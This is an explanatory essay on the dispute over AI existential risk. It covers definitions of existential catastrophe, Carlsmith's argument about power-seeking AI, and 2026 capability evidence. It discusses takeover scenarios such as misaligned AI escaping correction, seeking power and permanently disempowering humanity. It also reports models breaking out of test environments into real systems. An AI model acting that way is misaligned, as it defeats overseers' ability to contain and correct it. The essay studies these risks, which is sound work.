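# Is there a sufficient argument that AI poses an existential risk, apart from the other harms it does?

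## The dispute and the different claims within it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or an equally drastic and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Some computer scientists, philosophers and heads of AI companies consider it one of the most serious dangers of the century. Others regard it as science fiction, or as a story that serves the companies selling AI, and they point to harms AI already causes, including biased decisions about jobs and credit, fraud, deepfakes, surveillance and lost work. The dispute reached the general public in the spring of 2023 and was still going on at the end of 2026.

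### Some basic terms

An AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text, images or other data and computes an output, such as the next word of a reply. Engineers set the numbers through training rather than by hand. A program runs the model on a vast stock of examples, compares each output with the desired one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to bring the model closer to it. Later training rewards whole answers or finished tasks. The resulting model often works very well, but its makers can't tell why it behaves as it does just by looking at the numbers. An AI agent is a model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that carries out a task in many steps without a person approving each one.

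An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its makers or users did not intend. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold, and then could not eat. Developers face a similar problem because they can reward only what they can specify or measure. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but many researchers expect it to come through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. The dominant scenario in the literature is a misaligned superintelligence that people can neither correct nor switch off. Misuse could also lead to existential catastrophe, for instance if someone used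 AI to design a biological weapon, and this would not require superintelligence.

### The letters of 2023

In March 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a new model, GPT-4. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter in response to the pace of AI development. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not quickly agree to one. More than 31,000 people eventually signed it. The letter raised concerns about two familiar kinds of harm, machine-made propaganda and the automation of every job, and about two existential risks, nonhuman minds that might replace us and the loss of control of civilisation. Its proposed remedies also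 varied, from watermarks on synthetic media to public funding for technical safety research.

A footnote to the letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the limits and risks of large language models, which produce text. Its authors, including the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, did not welcome the citation, and DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded, published their reply on 31 March. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. They wanted the debate to address the exploitation of workers and mass taking of data behind the products, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted regulators to make companies disclose their training data and take responsibility for their products'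 output. They also called longtermism, the outlook they saw behind the letter, a dangerous ideology. Longtermism is the view in moral philosophy that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions.

On 30 May another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, released a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it (Goudarzi, 2023), including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that they hoped a short statement would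 open up discussion. The statement did not mention present harms, although the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called it crucial to address them as well.

A June editorial in the journal *Nature*, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", took the opposite view. According to Swoboda and colleagues, it complained that talk of doomsday encourages nations to race one another, which brings investment to technology companies and weakens calls to regulate them. It also complained that such talk lets a small circle of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of what the risks are. In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) replied that the editors seemed to make the absurd assumption that nobody can worry about two things at once. Huw Price, a philosopher, and Matthew Connelly, a historian, have both held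 directorships at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so they were not neutral about the field. But they took no side on whether the danger is real, and argued only that *Nature* had no adequate grounds for dismissing it.

### The parties

The exchange of 2023 drew wider attention to a conflict between two research communities that was already several years old. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Häggström (2024), who works mostly on the safety side, describes the difference as largely one of emphasis. People in AI safety mainly study what happens once AI is capable enough to rival humanity for control, and how to keep its goals compatible with human values, while people in AI ethics mainly study problems with the technology already in use, including bias, deepfakes, privacy, intellectual property and the energy used in training.

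*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects the criticisms that AI ethics and AI safety researchers make of each other. Ethics researchers accuse safety researchers of assigning probabilities to catastrophes without evidence, of coming from a narrow, affluent social circle, and of drawing money and talent away from helping people whom algorithms hurt today. Safety researchers answer that their critics use words like "fearmongering" instead of arguments, and that attending only to present algorithms may be futile if a much larger disaster is coming. Bristow and colleagues consider both portraits caricatures, and many people fit neither. But they find that the two communities do disagree about how likely AI is to get out of control, and that their values differ. Safety research tends to express concern for the greatest number of people, including future generations,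 while ethics research tends to express concern for those who already carry the heaviest burdens. The two communities still support many of the same regulations, and both doubt that technology companies take their responsibilities seriously.

The AI companies are a separate party to the dispute, and their position is odd because some of their leaders signed a warning about extinction while building the systems it concerned. The other parties are governments, investors and independent critics of the technology.

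### September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the competitive pressure on it, but did not call it fake. According to Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, Coxon had been at Anthropic for roughly four months and left two months before his shares in the company would have vested. His post passed 150 million views within days.

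Departing researchers had issued such warnings before, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, observed that this time senior staff still at the company publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (preventing misalignment), wrote that Coxon was correct, and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes him more fully, including a qualification that many retellings dropped. Hubinger thought the risk from present models was low, and feared a superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. The timing also helped draw attention to the story. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with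 warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

The replies came quickly and resembled those of 2023. A Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, the technology critic Paris Marx compared the scenario to the plot of a science-fiction blockbuster and advised caution about an industry's account of its own product. Philip Ball, in Prospect, objected that journalists had let AI developers set the terms of debate, and listed risks he thought were already evident, from the theft of intellectual property to the displacement of jobs. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* is also sceptical but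 does not dismiss Coxon. It doubts that anyone has a basis for the probability figures, but also distrusts the reflex on the left to treat the whole affair as corporate scare talk. Around the start of December, Gebru was still making the 2023 argument. Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* reports her telling CNN that hypothetical scenarios about autonomous machines draw attention away from discrimination and concentrated power.

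### Why "near-term" and "long-term" mislead

Writers on the subject long sorted these concerns by date, calling bias and fraud "near-term" issues and loss of control a "long-term" one. The labels made some sense in 2020, when the most ambitious forecast of transformative AI, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, put the median about three decades away. Häggström notes that many estimates had fallen below ten years by 2024, and he proposed dropping the labels. The events of 2026 strengthen his case. Hubinger's figure covers one decade, and Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's centre for AI standards, went further. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

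"Near-term" is no better as a name for bias and discrimination, which, as Bristow and colleagues note, will be around for the foreseeable future. The two labels also make one group sound short-sighted and the other far-sighted. If the forecasts are roughly right, most of the people at risk of dying in an extinction are alive now, and one can object to their deaths without any theory about distant generations. The old labels obscure this by suggesting that only a longtermist could care about extinction.

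### Truth, priority and attention

People on both sides of this quarrel move between three different claims, often within a paragraph.

The truth claim is that AI poses an existential risk. Hubinger asserts it. Meredith Whittaker, an AI ethicist whom Häggström quotes, rejects it, calling the risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". The relevant evidence is about AI systems and the people who build them: how capable the systems can become, whether they will act on aims nobody intended, and whether anyone could stop them.

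The priority claim is that existential risk deserves more effort than present harms do. Hinton comes close to this claim when he calls the possibility that digital intelligence will replace us "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination", though he adds that bias and discrimination need urgent action too. Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", took the opposite view when responding to the pause letter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Judging between them requires knowing how large each danger is, what an extra year of work on it would achieve, and how to weigh a possible loss to everyone against a definite injury to some.

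Another claim, the attention claim, is that talking about existential risk harms other causes. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, makes it in the passage Ball quotes, warning that building regulation around "a future fantasy" means giving up on governing the technology we have. Researchers can test this claim by looking at news coverage, grants and bills in parliament.

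The DAIR reply contains all three disputes. It calls the "powerful digital minds" imaginary, which denies the truth claim. It says concern should go to exploitative companies instead, which is a claim about priority, and that it is dangerous to distract ourselves with visions of apocalypse, which is the attention claim. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, says both that extinction by 2030 will not happen and that the constant focus on it has made matters worse. Either reply may be right on every claim it makes, but each claim needs its own support.

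If a careful study found that legislators dropped a bill on algorithmic discrimination because the extinction statement had taken up their time, it would strongly support the attention claim, but it would not be evidence about whether a superintelligence would escape control. Likewise, proof that the risk is real would not settle whether talk about it crowds out other work. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, accept the danger but insist that people should keep discussing present harms.

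If executives profit from making AI sound dangerous, that is a reason to discount what they say. Coxon's forfeited shares are a reason to think he was not trying to raise the share price. Neither fact bears directly on what AI will do. Marcus defends Coxon as a witness to what people inside the two companies think, but disputes his forecast. Hubinger and Marks confirmed that the insiders' belief is sincere, which leaves open how much it should count as evidence.

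The three claims are not wholly independent, because whether the risk should take priority depends partly on whether it is real. If the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI were practically nil, nobody could justify putting it ahead of present harms. Häggström, though sympathetic to concern about the risk, grants that there would then be a strong case for moving resources elsewhere. But even a real risk need not take priority, since it might be very small or there might be little that anyone could usefully do about it.

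## What makes a harm existential

Whether AI poses an existential risk depends partly on what counts as one. All common definitions include human extinction, but they differ on whether to include disasters that people would survive, such as several of the outcomes that AI researchers fear.

### Bostrom's and Ord's definitions

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they threaten and how badly those people would fare. The scope of a risk can be personal, local or global, and its intensity "endurable" or "terminal". A stolen car is a personal, endurable loss, while a fatal crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable, because humanity can recover from the damage or cope with it. Existential risks are global and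 terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

A disaster that is global but endurable is now usually called a global catastrophe. Bostrom's examples include a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years. He added that "endurable" did not mean acceptable, and that for persecuted peoples such an empire could well be terminal. *Calamity Theory*, a book critical of the field, objects in its chapter *Endgame Philosophy* that he set the threshold needlessly high and demoted mass suffering to a lesser class. His tone gives the objection some support, since he also called history's worst disasters "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". The objection is weaker against the distinction itself, because one can separate harms humanity could recover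 from and harms it could not without deciding which deserve more effort.

In 2013 Bostrom reworded the definition to cover "premature" extinction and the loss of humanity's potential for "desirable future development". The definition needs the word "premature" because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, as the Oxford philosopher Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). The word "desirable" makes the definition openly depend on values, since people have to judge which developments qualify.

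Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, gave a shorter definition, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and divided it into extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, and an unrecoverable dystopia, where civilisation survives in a terrible form that nobody can change. He left the threshold vague, requiring only that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains" (quoted by the research group Convergence Analysis).

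"Humanity" is also less clear than it looks. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, imagines a future with no human bodies but billions of minds running on computers, copied long ago from human brains and psychologically much like us. Many people would hesitate to call that extinction. Greaves allows that an AI takeover that wiped out humanity need not be an existential catastrophe, from an impartial point of view, if the AI went on to create vast numbers of beings with good lives. The takeover would still have killed eight billion people, so this kind of definition is a poor basis for an objection to AI that is mainly about those deaths.

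### Judging by the result or by the odds

Greaves's paper surveys ways to define "loss of potential" precisely. The simplest definition counts only premature extinction, but this leaves out permanent tyranny and collapse, which people who study existential risk also want to prevent.

Another way is to judge after the event, so that an existential catastrophe is whatever in fact destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Awkwardly, nobody living through a takeover could then be sure whether it was one, since the regime might fall after a century. Helping a stranger across the road would also be an existential catastrophe if it happened to change who was born later and one of those people founded a permanent world tyranny.

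Greaves therefore prefers to judge by expectation. The expected value of the future is the average value of all the ways it might go, with each weighted by its probability. Let V be that value before some event, V₁ the value after it, and V₀ the value if humanity went extinct at once and without pain. The event is an existential catastrophe if

V − V₁ > α(V − V₀),

where α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. In words, the event must destroy most of what immediate extinction would destroy.

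One of her cases shows why the definition has to account for probabilities. A global dictatorship takes over, and its technology makes it almost certain to last until humanity dies out, with a 1% chance that people will overthrow it. If "potential" means the best future still possible, the takeover has destroyed none of it, because a free and flourishing world remains possible. But suppose V is 100, V₀ is 0, and the future is worth 5 if the dictatorship lasts and 100 if it falls. The expected value after the takeover is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100, or about 6. Roughly 94% of the value has gone, so the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe even by the stricter threshold.

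Bad news can also lower expectations without doing any damage. In another of Greaves's cases, a dictatorship has secretly made itself permanent, and its subjects later find out. Their expectations fall when they find out, but the catastrophe happened when the regime took power. Greaves therefore considers what an event would cause rather than what it would reveal. She also requires the loss to be permanent, which excludes an enormous but brief episode of suffering after which life returns to normal. Her final definition is an event that causes "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". She argues that "potential", properly understood, amounts to expected value, so her definition is closer to Bostrom's and Ord's than the wording suggests.

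Any such threshold leaves out permanent losses of moderate size. If some early decision about AI made the whole future a third worse than it would have been, the damage would be immense and irreversible but not existential. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue on these grounds in *Beyond Existential Risk* that people who care about the long run should not concentrate on existential risk alone. That focus would make sense if likely futures were either extremely good or nearly worthless, which they doubt. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, the forum version of their argument, replied that most ways of locking in bad values or institutions would leave less than a tenth of the future's value, and so would count as existential. Neither side can measure the value of whole futures, so the disagreement will probably last.

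### Parfit's comparison

These definitions use extinction as the benchmark for the worst that can happen. The best-known argument for doing so is in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much larger than the difference between peace and the lesser war. Most people would say the opposite, because with today's population the lesser war would kill about eight billion people and the total war about 80 million more. Parfit's reason was that civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years. The survivors of the lesser war could rebuild, and nearly all of human history might still lie ahead of them, but the total war would end that history.

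Parfit was right about what most people would say. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put the comparison to members of the public, with 80% dying in the middle case instead of 99%. Among those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, only 23% in Britain and 19% in the United States judged the second difference, between 80% dying and everyone dying, to be the larger. Reminding people of the long-term consequences raised the figures to 50% and 39%. Telling them that the survivors' descendants would enjoy a very long future, better than today in every way, raised them to 77% and 67%. Many people seem to focus on the immediate deaths at first, but accept Parfit's reasoning once they are told to assume a future as good as he hoped for, or better.

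Some moral philosophers reject the reasoning itself. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, argues from contractualism, on which an act is wrong if someone could reasonably object to the principle behind it. People who never exist cannot object, so on her view causing extinction is wrong because of the pain, early death and psychological trauma it brings to people who do exist. By that measure, Parfit's second gap is the smaller one. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, draw on Parfit's later work to reply that coming into existence can be good for a person even if it is not better for that person than never existing. Possible people might then have a claim on us, though a different one from the claims of the living.

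Jeff McMahan, who considers extinction the worst outcome practically possible, argues that if the misery a child would suffer is a reason not to have it, the happiness another child would enjoy should be a reason to have that child. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, thinks the cases differ because the miserable child exists in the world where things go badly for it, while the happy child who is never born does not exist in the world where it misses out. She holds that a loss does not count against a world if the person who loses out never exists there. Her position is close to the common view that nobody has to have children, but those who do must treat them well.

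Some philosophers doubt that human survival is good. David Benatar thinks it would be better if there were no more people, and Todd May argues that the torment humans inflict on animals might make our extinction desirable. Mogensen, by contrast, notes that one can care about extinction without counting future lives, because humanity is a valuable thing that already exists and is worth conserving.

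This dispute affects how much worse extinction would be than a global catastrophe. It matters much less to whether extinction would be terrible, since Finneron-Burns holds that the deaths of everyone alive are enough to make causing it wrong. Tyranny also stays on the list either way. Greaves expects that even people who see nothing especially bad in extinction would consider a permanent totalitarian takeover an existential catastrophe, though they would need some other benchmark to explain why.

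### Timing, probability and cause

None of the definitions specifies when the harm must occur. Bostrom's first man-made example, the 1945 atomic bomb test, involved neither the far future nor a machine with its own aims. Before the test, some of the bomb's builders worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which would have killed everyone at once.

Physicists now know that the first atomic bomb could not have ignited the atmosphere. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because the people deciding whether to run it could not rule that out with what they knew. He treats probability as a third dimension of risk, separate from scope and intensity, so an existential risk may be likely or remote. Calling a risk "speculative" describes the evidence for it. The size of the possible loss may affect how much evidence people should demand before acting, but that is a separate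 question from whether the loss would be existential.

An existential catastrophe may also happen long before its worst effects. Ord dates it to the point of no return, so if people this century made a disaster in the next century unavoidable, the existential catastrophe would have happened this century.

### Four hard cases

Suppose someone uses AI to design a virus that kills a tenth of the world's population. More than 800 million people would die, perhaps within a year or two, and no event in history has killed so many. This would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one, because nine tenths of humanity would remain, with most of their knowledge and institutions. Bostrom counts the Black Death, which killed far more than a tenth of Europe's population, among the disasters that did not determine humanity's fate. The pandemic could still add to existential risk, for example by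 raising the chance of a later, permanent collapse from 5% to 7%. Several such harms might together cause an existential catastrophe that none could cause alone, a possibility Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls accumulative existential risk.

A nuclear war with survivors is harder to classify because it depends on whether they recover. Bostrom did not count an exchange between India and Pakistan, but thought an all-out war might qualify even if people survived, because earlier generations had used up the most accessible coal, oil and ores, and a primitive society might never rebuild. Judging by odds and judging by result can lead to different answers here. Suppose the survivors have a 90% chance of full recovery and otherwise never recover. The expected loss is then about a tenth of humanity's potential, too little to count as existential. But if they never recover, a historian judging by the result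 would call the war an existential catastrophe. An advantage of Greaves's approach, judging by odds, is that people can use it while they still have decisions to make.

Permanent tyranny backed by AI is the clearest of the four cases. It is existential under Bostrom's, Ord's and Greaves's definitions, even if the population stays at eight billion. Only a definition limited to extinction excludes it. It differs from the ten-year Reich in being permanent. Past tyrannies depended on soldiers and officials who could desert and on rulers who grew old. Greaves's example supposes that advanced technology removes such weaknesses.

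In the last case, which divides people most, everyone is healthy, safe and well entertained, but AI systems make every important decision and nobody can take the power back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists this among the existential outcomes as permanent disempowerment, the lasting loss of meaningful influence and of any means to restore it. It adds that disempowerment need not begin with a disaster. Ord would probably agree that many versions of this case are existential. He argues that merely freezing civilisation in its present state could be an existential catastrophe, and compares it to parents choosing not to educate a child. The child does not suffer at the time, but may lose most of what its life could have been.

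Under Greaves's definition, whether losing control to AI is an existential harm depends on what makes a human future valuable. If the AI systems looked after people very well forever, little or nothing would be lost if only well-being matters, but the loss could be enormous if governing oneself is a large part of what makes that future worth having. Counting the case as existential therefore requires a moral judgement about self-government as well as a prediction about AI. That judgement is reasonable, partly because people who had lost all control would have no remedy if their comfort ended. But someone can reject it and still believe that AI might take control.

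### One word for several dangers

People arguing publicly about AI rarely make these distinctions. Swoboda and colleagues found that writers use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" as if they meant the same thing, and that advocates do this as much as critics. Among the critics, Joy Buolamwini's book *Unmasking AI* moves between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without distinguishing them, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, has switched between "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks". Among the advocates, Yoshua Bengio appears to treat "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. Some writers also confuse the risk with the event. Convergence Analysis quotes a paper that gives each pandemic a one in ten thousand chance "of causing an existential risk", which presumably means a chance of causing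 extinction.

Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge the broader philosophical usage but propose that "existential risk" should mean the risk of extinction, since most of the current debate is about that. This makes the claim easier to understand but harder to prove, because extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe in the broad sense and so can't be more probable than the whole class. It also leaves out much of what people fear from AI. Only the broad sense covers both Hubinger's warning of AI killing all humans and Christiano's warning of an irreversible loss of control, which might kill nobody.

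An argument about biological weapons shows how easily the senses of "existential" get mixed up. Swoboda and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used an AI system built to find medicines to design poisons instead. It produced thousands of candidate chemical weapons, some of them potentially deadlier than any known. Swoboda and colleagues add that similar methods could be applied to pathogens. Suppose this is right, and a small group could use such a pathogen to kill hundreds of millions of people. That would establish a catastrophic risk. If a newspaper then reports that AI poses an "existential" risk, it draws a conclusion the argument doesn't support. That conclusion would need a further reason to think that the pathogen would kill everyone, or that the survivors would never recover.

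Sceptics can make the same mistake in reverse. Someone might show that no pathogen would reach every island and research station, and conclude that AI poses no existential risk. At most this would show that a pandemic is unlikely to cause extinction, not whether an AI-backed regime could make itself permanent.

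## The argument for existential risk, and its premise about AI's power

Public warnings about AI rarely spell out their reasoning, so it is hard to tell which step a critic rejects. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) divided the reasoning into six premises and gave each a probability. Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on existential risk, cautioned that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. His argument covers only one route to existential catastrophe, in which misaligned AI systems take power from people. It leaves out rulers who use obedient AI to hold power permanently, so refuting it would not show that AI poses no existential risk.

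### The six premises

The argument is about systems that Carlsmith calls APS, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. A system is advanced if it outperforms the best humans at some of the tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military or political strategy, hacking and persuasion. It should be good enough to automate those tasks more or less completely. It plans if it uses a model of the world to choose actions that further its objectives. It is strategically aware if that model covers the effects of having power, so that it could predict, about as well as a person can, what would happen if it had more computing power or someone tried to turn it off.

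AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, counts as a planner, but its model of the world covered only the Go board. A thermostat does not plan. A language model does not qualify just because it writes a good business plan on request, since it has to use plans to pursue its own objectives. An APS system does not have to be a superintelligence, because it needs to beat the best humans at only some of the listed tasks.

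Carlsmith set the deadline at 2070 so that many of his readers, or their children, would live to see whether he was right. Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| | Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
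| 3 | It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, yet still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4 | Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5 | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6 | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

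None of the six premises is about biased decisions, fraud, surveillance or lost jobs. Premise 4 comes closest, because it requires a trillion dollars of damage, which Carlsmith compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas, but that damage has to come from AI systems seeking power. The argument does not reach its conclusion by adding up harms. The amount of harm AI does now does not determine whether the premises are true, though the behaviour of today's systems may be evidence for or against some of them.

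### The arithmetic

Multiplying the six numbers gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for takeovers by AI that did not fit every premise. He did not trust the figure to be exact. When he put low and high values into each premise, the result ran from about 1% to about 40%, and his own best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, without saying in his note which premises had changed. The 5% is therefore an old forecast that its author has withdrawn, though his way of breaking up the question is still useful.

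If the first premise, that people can build such systems, is now certain, the product of the other five is about 8%, less than three percentage points above the original answer. The second premise also looks more likely to be true than it did in 2021. Carlsmith's main doubt about it was that specialised tools might do most of the work without planning or strategic awareness, but AI companies now compete to sell agents that plan and act. If both premises are certain, the product is about 10%.

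The first premise would have to be very improbable to make the risk negligible. At 10%, with the other numbers unchanged, the product falls to 0.8%, but Carlsmith already thought in 2021 that anything below 10% was "weirdly confident". Most of the remaining doubt in his calculation comes from premises 3 to 5, which are about what AI systems would aim at and whether people could stop them.

These calculations hold the probabilities of the later premises fixed, which is artificial. Carlsmith gave premise 3 only 40% partly because 50 years is a long time for researchers to learn how to control an AI system's objectives. If APS systems arrive in 2028, researchers will have had only a small part of that time, and 40% may be too low. Early arrival also means that the dangerous systems will resemble present ones, so experiments on present systems tell us more, and their results could raise or lower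 the estimate.

### Whether many premises make the answer too low

Arguments of this form invite a mistake that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the danger of misaligned AI, calls the "multiple stage fallacy". People hesitate to give any single step a very high probability, so dividing an argument into enough steps can make almost any conclusion look improbable. For example, if six steps should each get 95%, the conclusion has a probability of 74%, but giving each step 80% lowers it to 26%.

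A related problem is that people find it hard to imagine the earlier premises being true. The probability of premise 5, that people lose control altogether, should be estimated for a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage in pursuit of power and earlier warnings did not prevent it. That world is in much worse shape than ours, so someone who pictures today's world instead will give too low a number.

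The conclusion can also be true even if a premise is false. Somebody might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, with no strong commercial reason, and lose control of it. Carlsmith accepts this and treats the product as a lower bound on the probability of a takeover by power-seeking AI.

Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, objects more to Carlsmith's framing than to his multiplication of probabilities. Carlsmith asks what would have to happen for a catastrophe to occur, while Lifland would rather ask what it would take to make catastrophe extremely unlikely. He thinks Carlsmith's question leads both Carlsmith and his readers to low estimates. He compares this to the researcher Nate Soares's objection that the risk may be more naturally described as a list of alternative ways to fail than as a chain of events that must all occur. The choice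 makes a large difference. If safety depends on five independent things all going right, and each has a 90% chance, the chance of failure is 41%.

But the alternative framing can mislead just as easily. A pessimist who lists ten independent ways to fail, and gives each a modest 10%, arrives at a 65% chance of disaster. Carlsmith's defence, which he also made in the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, is that some outcomes do require many things to happen, and that an argument with few premises hides how many. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also restated it as a series of ways for things to go well. He admitted that these checks were weak, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. The objection is a good reason to think 5% was too low, but it does not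 supply a better figure. A critic can also reject premise 3 or 5 outright, however many premises the argument has.

### Reasons to expect machines to outmatch people

The general argument for the first premise is that human brains are far from the limits of what a thinking system could be. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern computer chip runs about ten million times faster. Signals in the brain travel at a few hundred metres a second, against 300 million for light in an optical link. A brain also has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, while engineers can build a computer the size of a warehouse. They can also copy a trained model far more easily than anyone can train another human expert. These differences make it hard to see why the best human should mark the upper limit, although they don't prove that speed and size lead to better thinking.

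Advocates often add an analogy with other species: humans control the fate of chimpanzees because we are cleverer, so we should be careful about building something cleverer than ourselves. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but weak. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice, he notes, but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people choose how to build and train AI.

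By the end of 2026 there was direct evidence for part of the premise. In October OpenAI released its system's solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. The system had an average budget of three hours of high-end computing per problem, according to *AI #189*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter on AI. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. According to *AI #196*, Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians had worked on these problems for decades, so it is no longer plausible that AI can only repeat what people already know.

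Mathematics, however, is unusually well suited to AI, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. A system can therefore make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works, and developers can train it on problems with a clear reward. There is no comparable check for a military strategy or a plan to win over a parliament, where the outcome may take years to emerge and depends heavily on luck. The mathematical results therefore establish superhuman performance in one branch of research, but are only indirect evidence about the other tasks on Carlsmith's list.

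### How fast AI is improving

If AI systems can speed up AI research, the remaining gaps may close sooner than past progress would suggest. Between August and October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent about eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing its staff. Anthropic rates its models on an index that combines many tests into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

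METR's broader judgement was more cautious. In passages quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that improvement on "well-specified tasks" was about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that about 80% of the current acceleration came from using AI in the research itself, a figure METR considered very uncertain. Staff mostly used the models as assistants rather than leaving research to them. In informal polls, they reported working up to 12 times as fast, but METR gave this little weight because people had put little effort into their answers and a company speeds up less than each employee feels they have.

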